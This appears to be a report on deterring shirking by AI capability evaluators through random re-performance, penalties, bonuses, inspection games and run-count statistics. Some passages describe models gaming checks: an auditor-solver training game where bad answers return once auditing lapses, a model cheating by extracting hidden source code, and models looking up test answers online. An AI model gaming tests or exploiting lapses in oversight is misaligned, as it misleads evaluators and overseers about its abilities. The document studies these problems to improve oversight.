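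Finally, somebody has to enforce the penalty. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if punishments are very high, which makes convictions more expensive to obtain. According to Dickens and colleagues, two of the most plausible reasons employers don't rely on large penalties are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. Suppose the overseer redoes 5 percent of evaluations and charges $1.85 million per flag, but an arbitrator finds this so harsh that it upholds only a quarter of the flags. The extra expected penalty for shirking then drops from $60,000 to $15,000, which is no longer enough to deter shirking. An overseer that can't count on the courts to uphold large penalties would do better to ask for $300,000 and check more often.

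### Putting money at stake in other ways

The simplest penalty is to refuse to pay for a flagged evaluation, but it is too small. If the fee is $105,000, the overseer would have to redo 88 percent of evaluations to deter shirking. The developer or overseer could instead hold back part of every fee until the time for redoing the work has passed. Holding back $11,500 from each of 40 fees would build a fund of $460,000 by the end of the year, about enough to cover the penalty for one flag. Once one penalty had used up the fund, the evaluator would have no more money at stake, so a fund of this size has the same weakness as a contract that ends after one flag.

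**Bonds.** An evaluator could also deposit the penalty before it starts work. In Dickens and colleagues' model, a worker posts a bond and loses it if the employer catches them shirking. The bond must be at least the gain from shirking divided by the chance of being caught, which is the deterrence condition with perfect detection and no false flags. An evaluator with little cash can't post a large bond. The same was true of most workers, but employers rarely asked for any bond, even though, as Dickens and colleagues point out, they could have asked for whatever workers had.

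A bond also gives whoever holds it a reason to find fault. Paying forfeited bonds to a third party helps less than one might think. Baseball teams give players' fines to charity, but an employer could still threaten to forfeit a worker's bond unless the worker accepted lower pay. An overseer could use a bond to press an evaluator in the same way. It would be safer for a separate body to hold the money and rule on disputed flags. (An overseer may also be tempted to skip the checks, which is a different problem.)

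**Paying an evaluator above the market rate** makes losing the contract a penalty, even if nobody can collect a fine. The idea comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which deals with officials who take bribes. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken) gives the result as a formula. For an honest official to do as well as a corrupt one, the extra pay has to equal the bribe times (1 − p) / p, where p is the chance of detection. With a $60,000 saving in place of the bribe and a 14 percent chance of detection, the premium is about $369,000, which is absurd for an evaluation that costs $100,000.

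The premium per evaluation can be smaller if the evaluator expects to keep the contract for a long time. Under the two-flag rule, the contract has to be worth $2.6 million more to the evaluator than its next best option. If it expects to do another 160 evaluations over four years, a premium of about $16,300 on each would be enough, ignoring interest. The incentive weakens as the contract nears its end, because the evaluator has less of the premium left to lose.

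Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the premium by charging officials an entry fee for the job, so that they earn the market wage overall. In theory the state could then check almost nobody. Olken objects that high entry fees would encourage the state to fire people without cause and sell their jobs again, a problem similar to the one with bonds.

A study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, which Olken summarizes, provides some evidence on how pay affects corruption. After the city began a crackdown on corruption in 1996, the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by nearly 15 percent, then rose by about 5 percentage points as monitoring eased. Higher pay for purchasing officers had a clear effect only in the later period, when hospitals that paid them 10 percent more had supply prices about 2.5 percent lower. This fits fairly well with the theory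 that extra pay doesn't deter cheating if nobody checks, and adds little if the checks are intense enough to deter it by themselves. But the study covers one city and a little over a year of the crackdown, and buying hospital supplies is not much like testing AI models.

The overseer could pay the evaluator a bonus whenever a redo finds no unexplained gap. An honest evaluator would pass a redo 95 percent of the time and a shirker that missed something would pass 30 percent of the time, so the arithmetic is the same as for a penalty. With a redo probability of p = 0.2, the bonus has to be about $462,000.

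A bonus avoids the problem of limited assets, but somebody has to fund it. An honest evaluator would earn about $88,000 in bonuses per evaluation on average, so the developer could cut the basic fee to about $12,000. The evaluator would then have to spend $4 million a year on work while receiving less than $500,000 in guaranteed income. A small nonprofit could run out of money if the overseer happened to pick few of its evaluations to redo that year. Bonuses also go to evaluators that guess correctly.

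**More checks after a flag.** Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that a regulator limited to small fines can deter more violations by inspecting companies more often after catching them breaking the rules. Suppose the overseer in the example can charge at most $300,000 and can afford to redo only a quarter of all evaluations. If it checks everyone equally, shirking adds $48,750 to the evaluator's expected penalty but saves $60,000, so the evaluator shirks every time.

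Now suppose the overseer redoes 10 percent of evaluations normally but 35 percent of the 20 evaluations that follow a flag. The evaluator will still shirk in normal times, but it will work honestly under the closer watch, where shirking would cost it an extra $68,250. It gets a flag after about 14 shirked evaluations on average and then does 20 honest ones. The overseer still redoes about a quarter of evaluations overall, but the evaluator now does 58 percent of evaluations properly. Harrington's approach is therefore useful to an overseer whose budget is too small to redo 31 percent of evaluations, which would deter shirking altogether.

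Kaplow and Shavell show that an authority can save on inspections by letting offenders report themselves and pay the average penalty they would expect if they stayed silent, which is lower than the full penalty. In the example, an evaluator that shirks at p = 0.2 expects to pay about $64,600. If it could admit the shortfall when it files its report and pay that amount, it would have no reason to hide it, and the developer would learn immediately that the test was weak. Charging only the $60,000 saved by shirking would be too little, because an evaluator that shirked and confessed would come out slightly ahead of an honest one, which still risks being falsely flagged.

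### Should evaluators earn more for finding danger?

Evaluators could be paid for each danger they find, as some software companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) used evolutionary game theory to test a similar idea for private auditors of AI companies. In this kind of model, participants copy others who are doing better rather than working out the best strategy in advance, and the researcher calculates how often each type of behavior appears in the long run.

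The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor either spends 1 unit of profit on good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, or spends nothing and catches nobody. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before choosing how safely to behave, but the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

Of the two ways Bova compared for the government to pay auditors, paying only for each unsafe company caught had almost no effect. Companies behaved safely when they faced a good auditor, so good auditors caught no one and earned no reward. These auditors then stopped investing, and the companies became unsafe again. Economists had already noticed a similar problem in law enforcement. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on a 1980 argument that enforcers paid per detection may hold back because strong deterrence reduces their income.

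The better method was to pay every auditor and take the money back if the government later found that the auditor had missed an unsafe company. A payment of slightly more than 1 unit, enough to cover the cost of good methods, led many auditors to invest in them and made companies safer when society would want them to be. Some auditors still became complacent and stopped investing. Very large payments backfired because auditors slowed down companies even when the risks were low. Adding a reward for catching unsafe companies weakened the effect.

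Rewards for catches failed for a reason that applies only partly to tests of dangerous abilities. A company can start behaving safely when a good auditor arrives, leaving little to catch, but a model that can break into a hospital's network will still have that ability, and a diligent evaluator could find it and collect the reward. Bova's other objection applies more directly. Auditors paid for reporting danger have a reason to invent or exaggerate it, especially when there is little to find. Their income would also depend on which models they tested, so an evaluator assigned harmless models could do excellent work and earn nothing extra.

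The model also optimistically assumes that the government discovers every miss by an auditor, while the overseer in the example catches only 14 percent of them. A payment that the evaluator must return after a flag would therefore have to be about seven times as large, relative to the cost of good work, as in Bova's model, and slightly larger still to allow for false flags.

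## Which reports to redo, and whether the overseer will keep checking

An overseer can read the reports before deciding which evaluations to redo, whereas the deterrence condition treats every evaluation alike. An evaluator that barely tried will rarely report a dangerous ability, so the overseer should be more suspicious of "not found" than of "found". Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s under the name costly state verification, using models in which one side knows a fact, such as how much a business earned, and the other has to pay to check it.

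### Checking the bad news

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) asks why companies usually promise investors a fixed repayment instead of more in good years and less in bad ones. In the model, only a company's owner sees what it earned, unless someone pays for an audit. If the repayment varied without an audit, the owner would always report the earnings that called for the smallest repayment, so the repayment has to be the same in every unaudited year.

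Under the best contract of this type, the owner pays the fixed amount when earnings are high and says they can't pay it when earnings are low. The investor audits only when the owner says they can't pay, and then accepts less. A bond works roughly this way, with bankruptcy as the audit. Insurance with a deductible is similar, since customers bear small losses themselves and the insurer verifies only large ones. In both cases, the audits go to reports that the reporter could gain money by faking.

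Townsend also found that this contract uses more audits than it needs. An owner who falsely claims to be short of money is certain to be caught, but a slightly lower chance of being caught would still keep owners honest. The investor could therefore save money by skipping a few of these audits at random.

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out how often to audit each possible report. The title alludes to Akira Kurosawa's story of bandits who demand tribute from a village, but the model fits a tax collector just as well. The collector doesn't know how wealthy each person is, can pay to find out, and takes everything from anyone it catches lying. In a numerical example, half the people have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and each audit costs 1. The collector does best on these terms:

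| Reported wealth | Payment up front | Chance of an audit | Refund if the audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – |

A person with a wealth of 3 who tells the truth keeps 0.8. Claiming to have 2 would leave them with 1 if they aren't audited and nothing if they are, and claiming to have 1 would leave them with 2 in two cases out of five. Both lies also average 0.8. A person with a wealth of 2 averages 0.4 whether they lie or not. Nobody gains by lying, and the collector ends up with 1.1 per person after paying for audits. Without random audits, the most it could get is 1, by charging everyone 1 and auditing nobody.

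People are most tempted to lie by reporting the lowest income, so auditors check that report most often. They don't check reports of the highest income, since nobody would falsely claim to earn that much.

The refund helps the collector by making it more expensive to lie. The collector could get an average of 1.6 from each person with a wealth of 2 by charging 1.6. Instead it charges 2 and returns all of it after a fifth of the reports. An honest person pays the same on average, but a richer person who falsely claims to have 2 pays 2 and can never get the refund. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) shows that the collector should raise the refund for a truthful audit as far as it can before it gives refunds to people it didn't audit, because liars would also collect refunds given without an audit. By the same reasoning, an overseer with money to spend on rewards should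 pay evaluators for passing a redo before it raises everybody's fee.

Border and Sobel's taxpayers care only about their average payoff, but most people also dislike risk. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that in very general circumstances, a government that wants to redistribute income should still audit some reports at random and reward the people whose reports turn out to be true.

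### "Not found" as the tempting report

For an evaluator, "not found" is like a claim of low wealth. It takes little work to produce and pleases the client. A false "found" is less of a worry, because the developer stands to lose from it and will probably dispute it. The overseer should therefore redo "not found" reports more often than "found" reports.

Redoing only reports that say "not found" may hardly change the sampling rate. Suppose that 38 of the 40 reports in the invented example say "not found". If the overseer picks its eight redos only from those 38, the rate rises from 20 percent to 21 percent, and the smallest penalty that deters shirking falls from $462,000 to $438,000. If only 20 reports said "not found", the rate would double to 40 percent and the penalty could drop to $231,000. Sampling by result therefore helps most in fields where evaluators find something fairly often.

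The overseer also shouldn't exempt "found" reports completely, because evaluators could then escape redos by adding a trivial finding to every report. An honest evaluator that happens to test harmless models will file almost only "not found" reports, so it will face more redos and more false flags than an equally honest evaluator that tests more dangerous models.

### Savings, stakes and suspicion

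The overseer can gain more by considering how much an evaluator would save by shirking. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a similar problem in benefits programs such as US Supplemental Security Income, where applicants have to claim less than $2,000 in countable assets and the agency can't verify everyone. In their model, for a given penalty, the agency has to audit a claim more often when a liar would get more money from it.

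Suppose shirking would save $120,000 on each of ten large evaluations and $40,000 on each of the other 30, so that the average is still $60,000. (These figures are invented too.) With a penalty of $462,000, the overseer has to redo 40 percent of the large evaluations and about 13 percent of the small ones to deter shirking, or eight a year in total. A uniform rate of 20 percent would also take eight redos, but the evaluator would still shirk on the large evaluations. Deterring that with a uniform rate would take 16 redos.

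Stakes matter most when the overseer can't afford to deter shirking everywhere. If it had money for only four redos, spreading them evenly across all 40 evaluations would give a rate of 10 percent, too low to deter an evaluator that cares only about money. It could instead deter shirking on half of them by announcing that it will redo 20 percent of the 20 evaluations where a miss would do the most harm, and none of the others. The overseer would have to publish the list, since an evaluator that didn't know which 20 were on it would face an average rate of 10 percent and shirk on all 40. But someone has to guess in advance where a miss would be worst, and a missed ability may be most dangerous where nobody expected it.

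Choosing which reports to redo by how suspicious they look works less well. When an evaluator reports "not found" without having searched hard, the report rarely looks odd, and evaluators can learn what does look odd and avoid it. An honest evaluator with a surprising but correct result would also have its work redone more often.

Redoing reports on a hunch also leaves fewer redos to assign at random. If the overseer spends two of its eight redos on suspicious reports, the random rate falls to 15 percent, and deterring a shirker whose reports look normal requires a penalty of $615,000. An overseer with a tip from a former employee should follow it up, but preferably from a separate budget. For routine checks, it seems best to sample "not found" reports at random, at higher rates where shirking saves the evaluator more.

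### A reporter that never learned the truth

In all of these models, the reporter knows the truth and decides whether to lie about it. But an evaluator that shirks doesn't know whether the AI can break into a hospital's network, because it skipped the work of finding out. If the AI can't, the evaluator's report of "not found" will still be correct.

Townsend also assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error, as do Border and Sobel. A redo can give the wrong answer, so an overseer can't fairly take everything from anyone who fails one, the way Border and Sobel's collector does with people who fail an audit.

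The theory fits better if the overseer is verifying the evaluator's effort, because the evaluator does know how hard it tried. The overseer could require every report to include a signed statement of attempts, tools and expert hours. An evaluator that admits to less effort than agreed would lose part of its fee, so its statement would need little checking. But nearly every evaluator would claim full effort, so the overseer would again be left with almost every report to check.

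### Why the overseer might stop

If random redos work so well that evaluators stop shirking, each $150,000 redo will turn up nothing except an occasional false flag. An overseer with other uses for the $1.2 million a year spent on redos will be tempted to skip a few, and later most of them.

Border and Sobel noticed this problem in their own scheme. Everyone reports truthfully, so the collector already knows what an audit will show. It may also have to pay a refund afterwards. An overseer that pays bonuses has the same two reasons to stop checking. A bonus of $462,000 for passing a redo would raise the average cost of checking an honest evaluation from $150,000 to $588,000.

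Evaluators might not notice for some time if the overseer stopped redoing reports. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that it is extremely hard to monitor whether someone is following a random audit policy, and that it may be impossible to see how much effort they put into an audit. But if the overseer were redoing 20 percent of reports at random, an evaluator would file 20 in a row without a redo only about 1 percent of the time. After half a year without a redo, the evaluator could reasonably conclude that the checks had stopped and start to shirk.

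Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. If the evaluator never shirks, the overseer saves money by not checking, but once the overseer never checks, the evaluator saves money by shirking every time. The situation is stable only when both sides are unpredictable, so that neither can gain by changing what it does.

Suppose the overseer values catching a shirker at $1 million, perhaps because of the harm this prevents. Let s be the share of evaluations on which the evaluator shirks. A redo is just worth its cost when

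s × 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $150,000

This gives s = 0.214. The overseer would stop checking if the evaluator shirked less than 21 percent of the time, and would redo everything if it shirked more. In equilibrium, the evaluator therefore shirks on eight or nine of its 40 evaluations a year. The overseer's sampling rate has to make the evaluator indifferent between working and shirking, and with a penalty of $462,000 that rate is 20 percent.

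A larger penalty doesn't reduce shirking in this game. If the penalty doubles, a sampling rate of 10 percent is enough to make the evaluator indifferent, so the overseer does half as many redos. The evaluator still shirks 21 percent of the time because the equation for s doesn't contain the penalty. Shirking falls only if redos become cheaper, more accurate or more valuable to the overseer.

| Invented case | Share of evaluations shirked | Sampling rate |
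|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 21% | 20% |
| Penalty doubled to $923,000 | 21% | 10% |
| Redo costs $75,000 | 11% | 20% |
| Redo catches 90% of misses | 17% | 15% |
| Overseer values a catch at $3 million | 7% | 20% |

The fine would reduce shirking if the overseer could keep it, because the overseer would gain more from each shirked evaluation it caught. With a $462,000 penalty, the share of shirked evaluations would fall to about 13 percent. But the overseer would also have a reason to flag honest work.

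These figures assume that every shirked evaluation missed something. If only half of them did, a redo would find something half as often, and the evaluator would shirk 43 percent of the time. If fewer than about one in five did, a redo would never be worth $150,000, so the overseer would do none and the evaluator would always shirk. That could easily happen with tests for abilities that most models don't have.

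Real overseers and evaluators probably wouldn't settle on exactly these numbers. They don't know each other's costs, and some evaluators would do honest work without any checks. An overseer that deals with the same evaluators for many years also has a reason to protect its reputation for checking, which a one-time game leaves out. Even so, an overseer that decides case by case whether to redo an evaluation has a reason to check less when evaluators behave well.

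### Binding the overseer in advance

If the overseer has to redo slightly more than 20 percent of evaluations, whatever it expects to find, shirking no longer pays, and an evaluator that cares only about money stops. The overseer still does about eight redos a year and spends about $1.2 million, as in the inspection game, but it no longer has eight or nine shirked evaluations a year.

A larger penalty is useful again, because it lets the overseer commit to a lower rate without causing more shirking. Das and colleagues prove a similar result for an authority that commits to its audit rates in advance. They assume that people always settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the authority, and still find that raising the penalty or making audits cheaper can only help it. They also find that the authority gains nothing by adjusting its rates after seeing the overall pattern of reports. This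 suggests that the overseer needn't lose much by fixing its rates. But the result assumes so many reporters that no single one can change the pattern, and an evaluator that files 40 reports a year might be able to.

**A public draw** is probably the simplest way to hold the overseer to its redo rate. Evaluators would file their reports by a deadline, and then a lottery that anyone can verify would pick the ones to redo. If it picked eight reports and the overseer published only five redos, anyone could see that three were missing. The draw wouldn't expose an overseer that did all eight carelessly, so somebody would also have to check the quality of the redos.

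**A ring-fenced budget** reduces what the overseer gains by skipping a redo. If $100,000 of the cost of each redo comes from a fund that the overseer can't spend on anything else, skipping a redo saves the overseer only $50,000, and the share of shirked evaluations drops from 21 to 7 percent even in the inspection game. But whoever provides the money may cut the fund after seeing several years of clean results.

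**Delegation** hands the checking to a body with different incentives. Border and Sobel speculated that their bandits could make their promises believable by swearing oaths to a vengeful god, or by creating a bureaucracy whose officials had their own reasons to follow the rules. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) models something like that bureaucracy for income tax. The government in the model can make binding promises only about totals, because the public can't see how it divides up its audit budget. If the government runs the audits itself, those promises aren't enough to match the result of full commitment. It can match that result by handing the audits to a manager whose pay depends on the same public totals.

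The manager can do better because it doesn't share the government's wish to save money once the tax returns are in. In the invented example, a sponsor could pay a separate body $160,000 for every redo it completes to an agreed standard. The body would make a $10,000 profit on each redo, whether or not it found anything, so it would have no reason to stop when evaluators became honest. Paying it $1 million per shirker caught would bring back the inspection game, because the body would lose interest in checking once there were few shirkers to catch. The sponsor would also need a long contract with the body, because otherwise the sponsor could cancel the redos when the body stopped finding anything.

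Pollrich's remedy is to keep the party that pays for audits partly uninformed. In his model, a supplier reports its costs to a mediator, who then picks a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The buyer sees the contract but not the report, so it stays unsure enough about the costs for an audit to be worthwhile. An intermediary could similarly hide evaluators' names from an overseer, so that the overseer couldn't stop checking those with good records. This wouldn't help if the overseer believed that all evaluators had become honest.

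Commitment also makes rewards believable. If the collector in Border and Sobel's example couldn't be trusted to give refunds and always took everything after an audit, random audits would lose their advantage, and the collector's net revenue would fall from 1.1 to 1 per person. Similarly, an evaluator that doubts it will receive a promised bonus has little reason to work for it.

### The same game between two AI models

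*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up an inspection game between a solver, an AI model that answers questions, and an auditor, another model that decides whether to check the answers. Training rewards replace money, so an incentive here just means that training makes a behavior more likely. The models don't have to think about rewards.

If checks are accurate, the game has one equilibrium:

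share of bad answers = (cost of a check + cost of a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

checking rate = gain from a bad answer / difference in reward between passing a check and failing it

For the invented overseer, the first formula again gives a share of 21 percent, based on a redo cost of $150,000, an average benefit of $700,000 from redoing a shirked evaluation and no cost for false alarms. If redoing an honest evaluation also cost the overseer $50,000 in complaints, the share would rise to 27 percent.

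Agarwal and colleagues note that training won't generally settle at this equilibrium. When the solver behaves well, the auditor learns to stop checking, which gives the solver an incentive to behave badly again. They therefore use a controller to change the rewards during training. The controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, both models train on it for a while, and the controller tests the pair on fresh problems before picking again. It favors sets that have worked well recently but keeps trying those whose performance is still uncertain. The controller's score is highest for correct answers that the auditor leaves alone and lowest for errors that the auditor misses, with a little credit when the solver declines to answer.

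In the main experiment, the solver and auditor were both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. Agarwal and colleagues counted every incorrect program as a hallucination. With changing rewards, the solver's hallucination rate fell from 61.9 percent of all responses to 28.6 percent. This final rate was 52 percent lower than the 59.8 percent achieved by the best of three methods with fixed rewards, one of which trained the solver without an auditor.

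Better checking doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement. The solver learned to decline hard problems, and the auditor caught fewer errors. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver gave wrong answers to 57 percent of the problems, compared with 84 percent for a solver trained on a simple fixed reward. But it solved fewer problems because it declined so many. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

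The experiment is therefore rather weak evidence about human institutions. It shows that adjusting both sides' rewards can work better than leaving them fixed, at least for one small model in a field where running the code shows whether an answer is right. An overseer of AI evaluations has no such test. Human evaluators also think ahead, so if they knew the overseer would reduce penalties after a quiet year, they might behave well for a year and then shirk. An overseer also could not rewrite its contracts as often as the controller changed the rewards.

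A sponsor could still apply the idea to the overseer by paying more for each redo if the overseer seems to lose interest as shirking becomes rare. The evaluators' contracts would not have to change.

Agarwal and colleagues also sketch a way to check the auditor. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of those it doesn't, and both models can lose rewards if the judge finds an error that the auditor missed. The random choice comes after the auditor decides and stays hidden from both models. Similarly, a second body could redo a few of the AI evaluations that the overseer had cleared.

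This design would also let an overseer redo both suspicious evaluations and a random sample of the others, and still estimate how common misses are. If it redid every suspicious evaluation and a random 10 percent of the rest, it would have to count each random redo ten times as much as a suspicious one. With only a few random redos, the estimate would be very noisy, because a single miss among them would count as ten.

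When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and rewarded it for declining, it learned to decline almost everything. This also suggests that an overseer can be too lenient with evaluators who admit unfinished work.

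## Telling a lack of effort from an honest difference in results

The main objection to random re-performance is that an overseer with better methods or a larger budget will often get a higher score even if the evaluator did everything it promised. A gap between the two results therefore does not by itself prove a lack of effort. An overseer that penalized every large gap would often punish evaluators for having less money or for having done their work a few months earlier.

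### Splitting the gap into three

The overseer can answer much of this objection with three reruns: one that repeats the original method, a stronger one, and one that follows the elicitation standard everyone agreed on before the work began. All three use the same snapshot, a fixed and stored version of the model, so a change in the model can't explain any of the difference.

| Comparison | Invented scores | What a gap suggests |
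|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report and like-for-like rerun | 28% and 30% | Noise, or a false report |
| Like-for-like rerun and rerun at the agreed standard | 30% and 60% | Missing effort |
| Rerun at the agreed standard and stronger rerun | 60% and 85% | Better methods, which the evaluator never promised |

This three-way split is this report's own proposal, not an established method. In the invented example, the stronger rerun scored 57 points higher than the evaluator reported, but only the 30 points in the middle row count as missing effort. If an evaluator claimed thirty attempts but made only three, the gap would probably appear in the top row instead, because a rerun with thirty real attempts would beat the reported score.

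To save work, the overseer can do the stronger rerun first and skip the other two if it finds little more than the evaluator did.

The middle comparison works only if the agreed standard is specific enough for someone else to follow, which "use good prompts" is not. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", but suggests judging a testing team by comparing its labor and skills with those of the attackers it stands in for. Based on that comparison, an agreement could specify, for example, two experts, two weeks and a list of tools.

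The standard should also cover what the evaluator tells the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of an AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps using tools. The agent had to find and run specialist scientific software. The information it received affected its score more than model size or the time limit did, and extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. An evaluator could therefore put in all the agreed hours and still get a low score because its instructions left out something the model needed.

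Nobody should be penalized for the gap in the bottom row, but it is still useful because the developer needs to know that the model can reach 85 percent. For this reason, Redwood Research recommends rerunning evaluations as methods improve.

### How large an honest gap can be

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for that model from September 3, 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

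The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. With both harnesses on the lowest setting above none, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. An evaluator would not have saved money by choosing the Standard harness, which cost about $26,000 to run at the highest setting, compared with $17,000 for the other harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, which is a good reason.

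OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to these features in July. It explained that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when a conversation got long. After OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support the same conclusion.

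An evaluator that used the official harness in June could fairly say it followed normal practice. If an agreement signed in October required the two settings, an evaluator that then ignored them would be falling short. The same gap in results can therefore count as better methods or as missing effort, depending on what the agreement required at the time.

Changing the harness sometimes makes little difference. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, which covers command-line tasks, lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.8 percent in one harness and 80.5 percent in another, each give or take 2.3 points. Honest gaps range from 3 points to 80, so no single tolerance could suit every evaluation.

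Different **scoring rules** can produce a large gap in results from the same runs. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
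|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. An evaluator and an overseer could start from identical transcripts and get results that differ by a factor of more than twenty, even if both worked hard and neither lied.

NIST, the US standards agency, argues that a solution undermines a measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. An overseer can judge this only if the evaluator wrote down its intent. NIST also describes how Scale AI, another tester, caught models looking up answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the tests, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent. If an evaluator had blocked the site and the overseer hadn't, the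 overseer would get a higher score even though the evaluator had done better work.

Results can also differ because the answer key changed. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) compares two systems that extract facts from documents by how much better each did on facts stated in a single sentence than on facts spread over several. The systems clearly differed under the original answer key. When the key was corrected, with the systems' answers unchanged, the order reversed, but by so little that it was effectively a tie. Lu and colleagues advise choosing the answer key and scoring rules in advance and declaring a tie when acceptable rules disagree. An overseer that did this would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real differences. In the paper's tests on translation systems, most of the ties declared by its method were false.

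### How many runs it takes

Suppose the model really does succeed in 30 percent of runs with the evaluator's declared method and 60 percent at the agreed standard. The overseer doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. It wants a false-flag probability of f = 0.05 and a detection probability of d = 0.7, as in the invented example. Since it only cares whether the evaluator's method did worse, it can use a one-sided test. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed on each side is

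n = [z_f √(2r̄(1 − r̄)) + z_d √(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂))]² / (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two success rates and r̄ is their average, 0.45. The values z_f = 1.645 and z_d = 0.524 come from the normal distribution and correspond to f = 0.05 and d = 0.7. The result is 25.3, so the overseer needs 26 runs on each side.

| Runs on each side | Smallest gap that leads to a flag | Detection probability (d) |
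|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 points | 0.38 |
| 26 | 23 points | 0.71 |
| 50 | 16 points | 0.92 |
| 100 | 12 points | over 0.99 |

With ten runs, the overseer can flag only gaps of 37 points or more, which is wider than the true gap of 30. It will catch the evaluator only when the measured gap is larger than the true one by chance, and the penalty needed to deter shirking nearly doubles. Smaller gaps take far more runs to detect, with about 214 on each side needed to tell 30 percent from 40 percent.

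Both sides of the middle comparison are reruns, so the overseer does all of these runs itself. But when it compares the evaluator's report with a like-for-like rerun, its chance of detecting a false report also depends on how many runs the evaluator made. If the evaluator made only ten, the overseer would detect a false report of this size only about 60 percent of the time, even if it did thousands of runs itself. The agreement should therefore set a minimum number of runs for the evaluator.

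When successes are rare, the approximation is poor and the overseer should calculate the chances exactly. Say the model got into the practice network in none of ten runs with the declared method and three of ten at the agreed standard. If the two methods were equally good, all three successes would still come from the agreed-standard runs about 11 percent of the time, which is too often to blame the evaluator at f = 0.05. With four successes, the chance drops to 4 percent, which is low enough. For the decision about releasing the model, though, even one genuine success shows that it can get in. An overseer will therefore quite often learn that an evaluation was wrong without being able to show that the evaluator was at fault.

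### Why fifty runs may not count as fifty

The formula treats runs as independent, but the same cause can affect many runs of an evaluation. If a missing software package makes a task impossible, ten failures at that task are evidence of only one fault. Different tasks in a suite may also depend on the same tool or the same line of the prompt. In Project Naptime, adding one sentence to the prompt raised a model's score on a group of tests.

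*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. A small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, over two sessions. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, which left 35 where the outcome varied. The number of times it solved each task in one session correlated at 0.92 with the number in the other.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a measure of how consistently agents perform. In the 128-task experiment it was about 0.66. If the overseer makes m runs of each task and the intraclass correlation is ρ, then n runs carry about as much information about tasks of that kind as

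n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With ρ = 0.66, ten runs at each of five tasks are worth about seven independent runs, not fifty. An overseer that wants to say something about the model's hacking ability in general should add tasks before it adds repetitions.

The same pattern can help when comparing two methods. If the overseer runs both on the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out and only the variation within each task remains. In the same experiment, using identical tasks reduced the standard deviation of the agent's total score from 1.75 to 1.01 percentage points. But the overseer should check which tasks a gap comes from, because a single broken task can produce one that looks like general neglect.

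### What people have measured

Total scores on large suites are fairly stable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two harnesses with two settings for randomness. They ran each combination ten times on 500 software repairs, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores among ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

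Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Two such runs matched for the first 93 tokens (pieces of words) before their wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. Zero temperature could also lower scores. One model's score fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, so an evaluator that chose this setting to make its work easier to reproduce could have lowered the model's score by 11 percentage points.

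Scores on single tasks vary much more between runs than overall scores do. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one model on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, but half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. On one office-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute about 54 percent of the variation in scores on their four-task benchmark to repeating the same configuration. An overseer that reran only one or two tasks would often find a large difference that was due to chance.

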